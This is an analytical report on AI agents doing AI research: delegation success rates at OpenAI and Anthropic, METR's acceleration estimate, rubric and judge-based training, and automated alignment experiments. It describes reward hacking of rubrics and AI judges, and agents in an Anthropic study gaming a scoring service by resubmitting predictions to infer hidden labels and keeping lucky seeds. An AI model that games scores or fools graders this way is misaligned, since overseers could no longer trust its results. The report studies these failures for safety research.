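OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed the tasks they gave the agents, which could greatly affect the success rate. Suppose an agent succeeds at 60% of routine tasks and 10% of unfamiliar ones. If researchers raised the routine share of their requests from 26% to 72%, the success rate would rise from 23% to 46% with no improvement in the agent. This probably didn't happen, because the September report found that researchers delegated more high-level and longer tasks as the year went on. If they also delegated harder work within each length band, the figures understate the improvement.

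The September figures also leave out every task whose outcome was uncertain. If 60 of 100 delegated tasks have a clear outcome and 30 of those succeed, the reported success rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 70%, depending on the other 40. Those 40 probably include much of the hard-to-check work, such as an explanation of a puzzling result that nobody ever confirmed, so even a record of real research can end up covering mostly the work that is easy to check.

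### Watching training runs and writing inference code

Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of tasks that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users.

Udinmwen (2026) writes in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents fail 75% of complex inference coding tasks. This overstates the problem, because the 75% includes any task that succeeded after a researcher made a comment or two. In the September report, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one intervention. If inference code were similar, more than half of all the inference coding attempts would have succeeded.

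The gap is still large, and it is the opposite of what we would expect if AI did best where results are easiest to check. People can run code to see whether it works, but it is harder to tell whether an agent monitored a training run well. If the agent misses a slow fault and the resulting model is disappointing, people may not connect that to the afternoon when the agent reported no problem.

Some of the gap may come from the scoring. Broken code tends to crash, but a missed warning may never be noticed, so a classifier could count some bad monitoring as success. Monitoring is also easy when nothing is wrong. If three-quarters of the checks are on healthy runs, an agent that always reports "no problem" will be right 75% of the time.

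Inference code is also only partly checkable. A quick test can confirm that the code answers one request correctly, but testing whether it stays fast and stable with thousands of simultaneous users requires a lot of expensive hardware. That second test doesn't fit Wei's definition of a checkable task, which requires checks that take seconds and can run in bulk.

Task length could explain the whole gap, but only if the two kinds of task differ greatly in length. In October, doubling a task's length lowered success from 46% to 35%. If success follows the kind of curve METR uses, with that slope, a task would have to be about 40 times longer for success to fall from 79% to 25%. A difference that large is possible, since checking on a training run might take a person ten minutes and changing the serving software might take most of a day.

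Missing context looks like a weaker explanation. OpenAI says its agents are excellent at troubleshooting its internal research infrastructure, which would be hard to do without learning how the company's systems work. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them. An agent can find a lot of that context in logs and documentation, though it may not be able to find out that another team is about to change the code it is editing.

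Reliability explains the difference better, because an agent watching a run can check again later and catch what it missed, while a change to inference code has to be right in every part. An agent that gets each of 20 parts right 93% of the time will get the whole change right only 23% of the time.

Size and reliability together seem to explain the result better than checkability does, so checkability is a poor guide to which delegated jobs will succeed today. This doesn't refute Wei's prediction, because the prediction is about how easily developers can train AI on a task, and they may not have trained much on this one. OpenAI could settle much of the question by comparing different kinds of work within the same length band.

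### The decisions people kept

According to the September report, people at OpenAI still set research priorities, judged which ideas and results to pursue, and decided whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Under that definition, the system doesn't choose or define its own tasks.

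OpenAI sorted its agents' output using Epoch AI's list of research tasks. Every category grew between January and August, but high-level planning remained a very small share of the text agents produced. This is only weak evidence that agents weren't planning, because a decision to abandon a line of research can take one sentence, while the code for pursuing that research may take thousands of lines. Planning would be a small share of the text even if agents did all of it.

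Anthropic divides work between agent and researcher in a similar way. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) relays an example from Anthropic in which its model Claude diagnosed a broken pipeline, fixed it and tested the fix, but left an engineer to decide whether the change should go live. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad request while a person supervised. The estimate should be treated with caution because it relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

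The logs contain little about whether the agents have good research taste, so the best evidence is what researchers told OpenAI in interviews. They criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop", meaning careless work in large quantities. They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed. But they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights about pretraining for the later GPT-6.2 Astra, and one researcher had "no confidence" that people's advantage in ideas would last. These accounts support the claim that agents are worse at judgement than at coding, but they give no reason to think that the agents' judgement has stopped improving.

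OpenAI also asked 101 people what they would hypothetically give up to keep using frontier agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its computing power. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey about AI use, partly because the sample was small and people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions. In METR's 2025 experiment, for example, developers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. The OpenAI survey shows that staff value the agents highly, but it doesn't show whether the research is better.

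Measures of volume have a similar limitation. OpenAI valued the median researcher's use of agents in October at $2,400 a day, based on the prices it charges customers. The agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it doesn't account for the quality of the code.

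### METR's estimate for Anthropic

If agents are speeding up research at an AI company, its models should be improving faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked for this effect, using unusual access to Anthropic's internal data. METR staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

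METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but called that judgement substantially uncertain.

The main public measure behind the estimate is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. The difference may be because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do, or because its earlier scores were too low.

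A measure that combines benchmark scores cannot show whether Anthropic's models are improving at work that benchmarks leave out. An agent that helps build a higher-scoring model has made a real contribution, but the model may have improved mostly on tasks whose results can be checked.

METR had other evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions, and it warns that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in more than one way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Outsiders therefore can't see the evidence on whether human judgement is holding the research back.

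In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out how much faster the researchers must be working if METR is right. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

1. A model's ability depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If extra compute did not cause the acceleration, software must be improving at two to three times its old rate.
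2. Software progress needs researchers' labour and compute for experiments. Suppose the two matter equally, so that progress is proportional to √(labour × compute).
3. With the same compute for experiments, labour must then rise by a factor of 2² to 3², or four to nine.
4. Good ideas get harder to find as research speeds up, so the factor today may be about ten.

Anthropic's staff informally report a similar speed-up, of about 12 times. But METR distrusts that kind of self-report, and Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain.

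If researchers used to spend a fifth of their time choosing problems and interpreting results, and AI did not help with either, they could work at most five times as fast even if everything else took no time. So if Cotra is right about a tenfold speed-up, such decisions may have taken less than a tenth of the working day, or AI may be helping with them too. A third possibility is that experiments now take so little work to set up that researchers can try several ideas instead of choosing carefully between them, although computing power still limits how many they can run.

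### Benchmark horizons and workplace horizons

Models look far less capable in company logs than on benchmarks. Naam compares the length of task they can do 80% of the time in each setting. Naam estimates 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September, reconstructed from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The estimates for real work are about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, so the benchmark estimate is 133 times the OpenAI figure and 177 times the Google one. When Naam matches the models across the two settings, the ratios are still 33 and 41.

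A rough check supports the OpenAI figure. A curve like METR's, drawn through the October success rates for the two length bands, gives an 80% success rate for tasks of about 16 minutes and 50% for tasks of just over two hours. On the tasks used by Kinniment and colleagues, the 50% point is about a working week.

Naam, like Epoch AI, blames test designers for choosing tidy tasks over messy real work. If that is right, the benchmark figure greatly overstates how much work a company could delegate.

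One reply is that researchers choose what to delegate. They may do an easy job themselves because explaining it would take longer, and give an agent an ambitious one to see how far it gets. OpenAI's warning about changes in delegation also applies, because if researchers kept giving agents harder work, the workplace horizon could grow slowly even while the agents improved quickly.

The two horizons also measure different things. METR mostly times people on a fixed set of tasks, whereas OpenAI estimates how long a human would need for whatever its researchers asked for. Some of those requests may be impossible, an objection Naam also considers. If 15% of the delegated tasks were impossible, perhaps because the idea was wrong, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. With a slope like the one in OpenAI's October figures, that would make the 80% horizon about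 eight times shorter.

Impossible tasks could therefore account for a large part of a 33-fold gap. They would shorten the 50% horizon much less, by a factor of less than two, but the gap there is still almost 20-fold. Much of that gap probably comes from the messiness Naam describes. A benchmark horizon is a reasonable guide to what an agent can do with a well-specified task, but a manager delegating next week's work should plan with the shorter figure.

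## Training AI on work that has no answer key

OpenAI's researchers still set priorities and decide which results to pursue. The company could try to train a model to make those decisions too, but the usual training method requires a score for every attempt, and nobody has a trustworthy score for a choice of research direction. Developers have tried several substitutes, with very uneven results so far.

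### How scores change a model

Most open reasoning models learn by a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics:

1. The model makes several attempts at the same problem.
2. A checker scores each attempt, for example 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. The training program compares each score with the group's average.
4. It adjusts the model so that attempts like the above-average ones become more likely, and attempts like the below-average ones less likely.

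The comparison in the third step is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where rᵢ is the score of attempt i and std(r) is the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the group's scores are. The result, Aᵢ, is called the advantage, and it sets the direction and strength of the adjustment.

Suppose four attempts score 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each right answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1 and each wrong answer has −1. Tacit skill is no obstacle to this kind of training because nobody has to explain what the good attempts did well.

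If all four attempts get the same score, each score equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) therefore keeps only problems with at least one right and one wrong attempt. The same limit applies to judgement, so the model also learns nothing from a reviewer who approves or rejects every research plan.

### When the grader makes mistakes

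Suppose a grader gives yes-or-no verdicts and is right 70% of the time, on good and bad attempts alike. A good attempt scores 0.7 on average and a bad one 0.3. The gap is 0.4, compared with 1 for a perfect grader, so 40% of the average signal is left.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives a general rule that the training signal equals the share of good attempts accepted by the grader minus the share of bad attempts accepted. A grader who tosses a coin provides no signal, and one who is wrong more often than right trains the model toward bad attempts. When the signal is divided by the standard deviation of the grades, it also depends slightly on how many attempts are good. Under the paper's formula, a grader who is right 70% of the time leaves 40% of the signal when half of the attempts are good, but only about 25% when one in ten is.

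In this theory, a weak signal slows learning but doesn't change the final result, and experiments roughly agree as long as the errors are random. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports a coding experiment in which the best average test score was 0.892 when the checker's false acceptance and false rejection rates were both 5%, and 0.869 when both were 30%. Each figure comes from a single run.

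Errors that follow a pattern do far more damage than random ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an arithmetic experiment whose checker accepted wrong answers if they contained the word "python". After training, the model was right 0.6% of the time, compared with 85.6% under a sound checker. In another study the survey covers, AI judges that were at most 81% accurate left the model worse than it started, while judges at least 92% accurate improved it. Random mistakes at the weaker judges' rate would normally only have slowed learning, so their mistakes probably followed a pattern that the model could exploit.

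Doctors who contradict their own earlier verdicts add mostly random noise to training, which more attempts can average out. A preference that all the graders share, such as a liking for confident prose, is much more dangerous because the model can learn to satisfy it every time. Measures of agreement between graders would not reveal this problem because they all have the same preference.

### Learning from comparisons

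A preference model learns from people's choices between two answers to the same request. It gives each answer a number s, chosen so that the probability of people preferring answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

A preference model gives each memo a number, and if lawyers prefer one memo to another 73% of the time, the two numbers differ by 1. These numbers can be used as scores in training. This avoids Polanyi's problem, because a lawyer can pick the better memo without being able to explain what makes it better. But, like an AI trained on lawyers' letters, the preference model learns which advice appeals to lawyers rather than which advice serves the client.

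*ClinAlign* (2026) turned clinicians' preferences into rubrics for 7,034 health questions and trained a model on them. The model did better than one trained on machine-drafted rubrics, both on HealthBench and on Arena-Hard, a test of general requests. AI judges scored the results. The preferences reached the trained model only as written criteria, so the study is not a clean test of preference models.

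Written criteria may have an advantage in training. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a judge using a checklist was less accurate than specialised preference models on a standard test, but produced better models when used for training. A checklist makes the grader look for particular things, so a pleasant tone may count for less.

### Rubrics that improved expert ratings

The strongest medical result with rubrics comes from Google. *ResidencyRL* (Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues, 2026) trained a version of Gemini 3.5 Flash in simulated consultations of up to 60 messages, drawn from 57,000 generated cases. Another language model played the patient. One patient, Wendi, has swollen lips and says she takes "a blood pressure pill", but names it only if the doctor asks. The doctor needs to ask because some common blood pressure drugs cause this kind of swelling.

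The rubric covered six areas, including diagnosis, management and communication, and took off points for dangerous mistakes. With patients who were deliberately difficult, the share of consultations that earned at least four out of five for diagnosis rose from 81% to 88%, and the model missed 31% fewer warning signs. Clinicians who did not know which model was which preferred the trained one in 87.6% of 97 cases. They preferred it more often for gathering information (90.7%) than for choosing an appropriate plan (75.3%).

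Part of this success comes from making the task easier to check. The scenario fixes the important facts of a case in advance, so the grader knows things that a doctor's colleagues would not. A real patient has no answer key and may have a problem that no scenario writer imagined. Liévin and colleagues say the model still needs testing with real patients.

*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar method to research plans. A language model read published papers and extracted from each one a research goal and ten features that a good plan should have. The model in training saw only the goal, while an unchanged copy of it graded the plans with the list in view, which made grading easier than planning.

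Machine-learning experts spent 225 hours comparing plans. They preferred the trained model's plan to the original model's for 70% of the goals, and approved 84% of the extracted criteria. On medical and other scientific goals, the improvement was 12–22%, but AI models judged those plans.

The experts judged the plans without anyone carrying them out. Each set of criteria came from one successful paper, so a plan that took a better route than the paper did could lose points. Goel and colleagues deliberately leave questions of novelty and value to the human researchers who set the goal. Their result is evidence that rubrics can teach a model to plan a study, but it doesn't show whether rubrics can teach it to judge which studies are worth doing.

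### Rubric scores that rise while answers get worse

When Tomei and Klein Teeselink rated which tasks AI could learn, they counted rubrics and AI judges as ways to verify work. Other experiments give reason to be careful about counting them.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained two small models to answer health questions. The smaller model's rubric score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria that physicians had written and training never used fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Its answers also became four times as long. When told only "My baby has a fever", it replied with about 10,900 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which was to avoid burying the referral in a long text.

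The main cause seems to be how the rubric combines scores. In a weighted sum, a model can miss the most important point and make up the lost marks on easier points. The researchers edited 300 answers from the untrained model to see what each scoring method would reward.

| Change to the answer | Weighted sum | Grouped criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 | +2.2 |
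| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −2.2 |

Merely rewording an answer moved the score by about one point, so under the weighted sum, deleting the key advice cost almost nothing.

An answer earns credit for a group of criteria only if it meets all of them and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. Suppose a group of five criteria is worth half the total score. If the model meets each of the other four 60% of the time, always meeting the fifth adds only 0.5 × 0.6⁴, or about 0.06, to its average score. If it meets the others 95% of the time, the fifth adds about 0.41. The model therefore gains little from meeting the easy criteria in a group it otherwise fails.

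Grouping raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8 without lowering the rubric score, but this was still far below the untrained model's 54.1. Length alone does not explain the drop after training, because cutting answers by 42% did not change the score on the physicians' criteria.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) found a similar reversal with a strong AI grader. Three leading models preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8% of questions when judging with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% without it. The trained model was more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

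About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for what they included. This is a natural way to write a rubric, since an expert can list what a good answer should mention far more easily than every way an answer could mislead. With a weak grader, the share of newly earned medical points that all three stronger judges rejected rose from 39% to 65% over training.

*OPD Before RL* (2026) found that its grader could also give high scores to responses that simply claimed to be correct. At one stage of training, all eight answers to 41.2% of the prompts got full marks, so the rubric could no longer separate good answers from bad ones on those prompts. *ConRub-Med* (2026) breaks such ties by comparing the answers in pairs. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tries to prevent gaming by hiding some criteria at random.

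In both of the main failure studies the judges were AI models, so no doctor confirmed that the answers had got worse. Physicians wrote the criteria for the first study, which makes it more convincing. So does a check in which judges from two model families still preferred the untrained model's medical answers without seeing a rubric. On writing tasks, though, both judges nearly always preferred the trained model.

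Clinicians judged that Google's model improved under broadly the same method. It started out much stronger, its rubric penalized dangerous mistakes, and its cases came with known facts. Any of these might explain the difference, but the experiments do not separate their effects.

### Graders that write out their reasons

A grader that reasons before giving a score should be harder to fool than one that scores immediately. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* by training models with both kinds of grader. They treated a larger AI model's scores as the standard of quality and trained smaller graders to imitate them.

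When models were trained with graders that gave no reasons, their scores from their own grader rose, but their scores from the larger grader eventually fell. With reasoning graders, scores from the larger grader stayed high, but when the researchers read the outputs, they found that the models had learned to write replies that persuaded AI judges without doing what the user had asked.

The trick also worked on judges that were not used in training. On a creative writing test judged by OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a small model trained this way beat the baseline, Gemini 2.0 Flash, about 90% of the time and ranked above several leading models. If the researchers had reported only the scores, this would have looked like one of the best results for training on work without an answer key.

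The two kinds of grader had agreed with the larger model about equally well on a fixed set of answers, so a developer choosing between them on that basis would have expected little difference. Training is a harder test, because the model being trained produces new kinds of answer until it finds one that the grader overrates.

### Waiting for the outcome

Some judgements turn out to be right or wrong if somebody waits. A developer can ask a model for a probability p and later reward it with

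1 − (p − o)²

where o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A model that gives a patient a 20% chance of returning to hospital scores 0.96 if the patient stays at home and 0.36 if the patient comes back. Stating its honest probability earns the model the highest score on average, so it gains nothing by sounding certain.

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), Benjamin Turtel and colleagues trained a fairly small model on questions from a prediction market. The model matched the accuracy of OpenAI's o1, a leading model at the time, and its probabilities were better calibrated. The researchers scored its forecasts against what actually happened, so persuasive writing could not improve the result.

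Predicting an outcome is only part of making a decision. A model could learn to predict verdicts from cases that went to trial, but those cases may differ from the ones that settle. Predicting which patients will return to hospital does not identify the treatment that would have kept them at home. In research, the obvious outcome to predict is citations, but training on them would bring in all the faults of citation counts.

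### Whether practice on checkable work carries over

Developers could also skip the substitutes and hope that skill at checkable tasks spreads to other work. It clearly spreads to similar tasks. *DeepSeekMath* trained its model on two collections of English mathematics problems, and the model's score on a Chinese mathematics test rose from 84.6% to 88.8%. Training also improved Google's medical model on cancer cases, a specialty the training didn't cover.

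Neither result shows that training a model on proofs and programs makes it better at advising clients, which is the important case here. In the first, skill transfers from one checkable task to another, and in the second, from one set of consultations to another.

Rubric training on open-ended questions has had mixed effects on tests with answer keys. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, rubric training on health questions lowered the smaller model's score on medical exam questions by 2.6 points and left the larger model's almost unchanged. Rubric training in science raised scores on difficult multiple-choice science questions by 3.6 and 6.9 points. Improving at one kind of work can therefore help with the other, but it does not always do so, even within medicine.

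The wider evidence is inconclusive. Epoch AI found that models trained to reason improved two to three times as fast as earlier kinds of model on the three measures where progress accelerated, which mostly cover programming and mathematics. We would expect this if practice on checkable tasks works very well for checkable tasks. Cooper and colleagues' results on philosophical arguments are mixed. Models that were stronger overall judged the arguments better, but longer reasoning typically did not help.

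### Anthropic and Toby Ord on levelling off

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argued that progress in AI was unlikely to stall. It reported that every ability the company could measure, including "squishier" ones such as code quality and success on open-ended tasks, "has so far followed the same curve". The philosopher Toby Ord replied that AI improves less on tasks that are hard to check, and may level off at a lower standard on them.

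The training mechanism suggests that slower gains and a lower performance ceiling would have different causes. Random grading errors are enough to slow progress. A lower ceiling requires something more, such as a grading flaw that the model learns to exploit or skills that practice on checkable tasks never teaches.

Anthropic's evidence on the harder-to-measure abilities is weaker than its wording suggests. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. But another copy of Claude decided which sessions had succeeded, partly by whether the user had to correct the agent, and people cannot correct a mistake they don't notice. The claim about code quality rests on the opinions of employees, many of whom thought Claude's code had gone from worse than human code to about equal, though they did not all agree.

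Anthropic's third test comes closest to measuring research taste. Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher had gone down an unhelpful path and asked Claude models what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether each suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. The best model won 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, with a margin of error of about 8 points on each figure because the sample was small. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time.

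All three measures did rise, which counts against any claim that judgement has stopped improving. They say much less about where it will stop. Take two invented skills that both start at a 5% success rate and follow S-shaped curves with the same initial growth rate, one levelling off at 95% and the other at 60%:

| Time | Levels off at 95% | Levels off at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 12% | 12% |
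| 2 | 28% | 24% |
| 3 | 50% | 39% |
| 4 | 71% | 50% |
| 6 | 91% | 58% |

Anthropic accepts that its curves may turn out to be S-shaped, and that more data and computing power might not produce the judgement of a great researcher. It thinks this unlikely because it has not seen the curve bend, but Ord's prediction would also show no bend early on. Until about time 2, a test with 129 cases could not reliably distinguish the two.

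An easy first step would be to use the ratings of office work that Mertens and colleagues collected at MIT. Each task could be rated for how easy it is to check, and then performance gains could be compared between easy-to-check and hard-to-check tasks of similar length. This would provide evidence about Ord's claim of smaller gains, but probably not about the ceiling, because the data cover less than two years.

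To find the ceiling, a developer could train copies of one model on increasing amounts of checkable work, with no rubrics or preferences. Experts would then rate the copies' research plans and legal advice without knowing which copy produced which. Anthropic's view would be supported if the ratings kept rising with the test scores, and Ord's if the ratings flattened while the scores climbed. The developer could then add rubric training to the copies that had flattened, to see whether scoring the judgement work directly raises the experts' ratings or only the rubric scores.

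## Experiments on automated alignment research and on expert oversight

Some alignment problems have a score that a program can compute, so AI agents can work on them much as they do on mathematics. In 2026 Anthropic gave Claude agents two sets of such problems, and they did very well. A third Anthropic experiment studied people making judgement calls while working with an agent. Its results suggest that it would be hard to maintain the division of labour that the first two point to, in which agents take the scored problems and people keep the judgement calls.

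### Learning from a weaker teacher

People may eventually have to supervise AI systems that are better at the work than they are. Researchers can imitate that situation now by using a small, weak model in place of the person. In this method, called weak-to-strong supervision, the weak model labels a set of examples, making some mistakes, and researchers train a stronger model on those labels. They hope the stronger model will outperform the weak one instead of copying its mistakes.

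In April 2026 Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave this problem to nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6. The main task was to judge which of two chatbot replies was better, and the student had about eight times as many parameters as the teacher. Success was the "performance gap recovered":

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the accuracy the strong model reaches when it trains on correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that reaches 64.6% has recovered 4.6 of the 20 missing points, so its PGR is 0.23. One that reaches 79.4% has a PGR of 0.97.

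Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best score was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days. Together they used 800 hours of agent time, which cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

Jengar (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task*, describes the agents as roughly four times as effective as the human researchers, based only on the ratio of their scores. Two people working eight-hour days for a week would put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. The two researchers were also adjusting existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. The experiment is good evidence that agents can greatly improve this score for little money, but weaker evidence about how they compare with a person given the same freedom.

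The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum. When all nine chose their own direction, they soon converged on a few approaches, so the researchers gave each a different and deliberately vague starting point, which led to faster progress and a higher final score. More detailed guidance, in the form of a fixed sequence of research steps, made agents do worse than those with no prescribed steps, because they could not run a small test of a doubtful assumption before committing to a full training run.

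### How the agents gamed the score

Wen and colleagues kept the correct test labels out of the agents' workspace. An agent had to send its predictions to a separate scoring service, which returned only the PGR. Some agents used the score to work out the labels of the five examples they were least sure about. They changed one prediction at a time, resubmitted, and saw whether the PGR went up or down. In an extreme case, an agent trained a model many times with different random starting values, kept the luckiest version and used it to train the next generation.

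Other shortcuts made the weak teacher unnecessary. On mathematics problems, an agent noticed that the most common answer was often the correct one. On programming problems, agents wrote tests and ran the code. That is a sensible way to check a program, but it doesn't show how to learn from a teacher who makes mistakes. The researchers therefore used the chat task for the main search and kept mathematics and code for checking whether the methods carried over.

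None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. Limiting submissions suppressed the cheating only when the limit was about ten across hundreds of hours of work. Under any practical limit, the agents used their submissions more carefully.

### Whether the methods carried over

The researchers applied two methods from the chat task to mathematics and code, changing only the settings. The better method worked on both, while the other worked on mathematics but failed on code. It relied on the strong model's guesses before training, which were much worse for code.

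A further test applied one method to Claude Sonnet 4 using Anthropic's production training system. The method, which had reached a PGR of 0.78, estimates how likely the weak teacher is to be wrong about each example and corrects the labels accordingly. The improvement was half a point, small enough to be noise. The researchers suspect this was partly because they tried only one simple way of getting the model's own opinion of each example. Other methods had also scored higher than this one, so another might still succeed.

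The transfer results matter more than the 0.97, because every score the agents received depended on correct labels. People supervising a model that outperforms them at a task would have no such labels, so agents could not repeat the search there. A method found on small models would have to work without being tuned against correct labels, and this experiment offers only limited evidence that it would.

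Wen and colleagues also question how much research taste matters. They suggest that if taste just means picking directions that turn out well, trying many directions may work as well. That is plausible when a training run takes less than two hours and ends in a number, but much less so for a research programme that takes five years and may not produce a clear result even then. They expect the bottleneck in alignment research to move from having ideas to designing evaluations that agents can improve on without overfitting. People would then be left with another task whose results are hard to check, and METR's staff still found AI's attempts at it unusable in November.

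### Ten failures that already had benchmarks

In a second study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose ten faults that public benchmarks already measure. They considered this work comparatively safe to automate because "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". They contrasted it with the hard-to-supervise work that Bowkis and colleagues consider dangerous to automate, and named two problems of that kind. One is scalable oversight, in which AI helps people judge work they could not judge well alone. The other is eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it knows even when nobody can check the answer.

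"Objective" slightly overstates it, since some of the benchmarks use a language model to grade free-form answers. Still, the agents could quickly get a score for any method, and the researchers took more care over that score than they had in the spring.

Each run worked like this:

1. Four agents searched the literature and wrote a shared survey of earlier methods.
2. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel. Each read the survey and a leaderboard of results so far, chose a method and described it in a short paper before seeing how well it worked.
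3. A monitor, also running Claude Opus 4.8, read the code. It rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model. A second monitor checked that the paper described the code accurately.
4. The agent trained a small model with the method for about 30 minutes.
5. A separate program scored the trained model, the agent posted the result, and the cycle began again, for up to 48 hours or until scores stopped improving.

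The agents knew the names of the three to five benchmarks that determined their score, but saw none of the test questions. For each fault, the researchers kept another benchmark secret from the agents to test whether the improvement was real.

For each visible benchmark, they calculated the share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that the method had closed. They combined these shares with a geometric mean, which drops sharply if any one share is low. If a method closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is about 57%, but the geometric mean is ∛(0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1), or 40%. A method that made no progress on one benchmark would score zero overall. This prevents a problem with weighted rubrics, where a model can make up for missing an essential item by earning easy points elsewhere.

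A model can also avoid saying anything false or harmful by becoming useless, so the researchers tested each trained model on academic knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions. They disqualified a method if the 95% confidence interval for its model's score on any of these tests fell entirely below the original model's. The tests would catch serious damage to these abilities but could miss small losses or damage to other abilities.

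| Fault | What the model does wrong | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in material it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape its answer | 60% |
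| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information when it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert steps to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

On the hidden benchmarks, the top method beat the untrained model for all ten faults. The gains also held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger than the ones the agents had worked on. The best independent check was Petri, an automated audit that tests a model in invented scenarios over several turns of conversation. The researchers had not used Petri to choose these methods, and the trained models behaved better in it for almost every fault. Agents that optimised a single benchmark did not find methods that generalised, so the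 variety of benchmarks seems to have mattered a good deal.

The largest model in the transfer test had about 14 billion parameters, which is small for 2026. In an early trial closer to real use, Claude Sonnet 5 acted as the researcher and trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Using only about 2,400 training examples, it brought that model's alignment scores close to those of the released version. Chen and colleagues caution that the scores cover only the ten faults, so the trial doesn't show that the two models were equally well aligned overall.

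### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues paid 28 alignment researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in the field, to spend up to eight hours devising a fix. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. On three of the seven, no human idea both passed the ability check and scored above zero. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

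The agents could revise a method after seeing its score, but the researchers submitted an idea and could not revise it. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and random variation typically moved each score by 3 points, the highest-scoring one would look about 8 points better than it was. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the comparison as a direct contest. They think it supports a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

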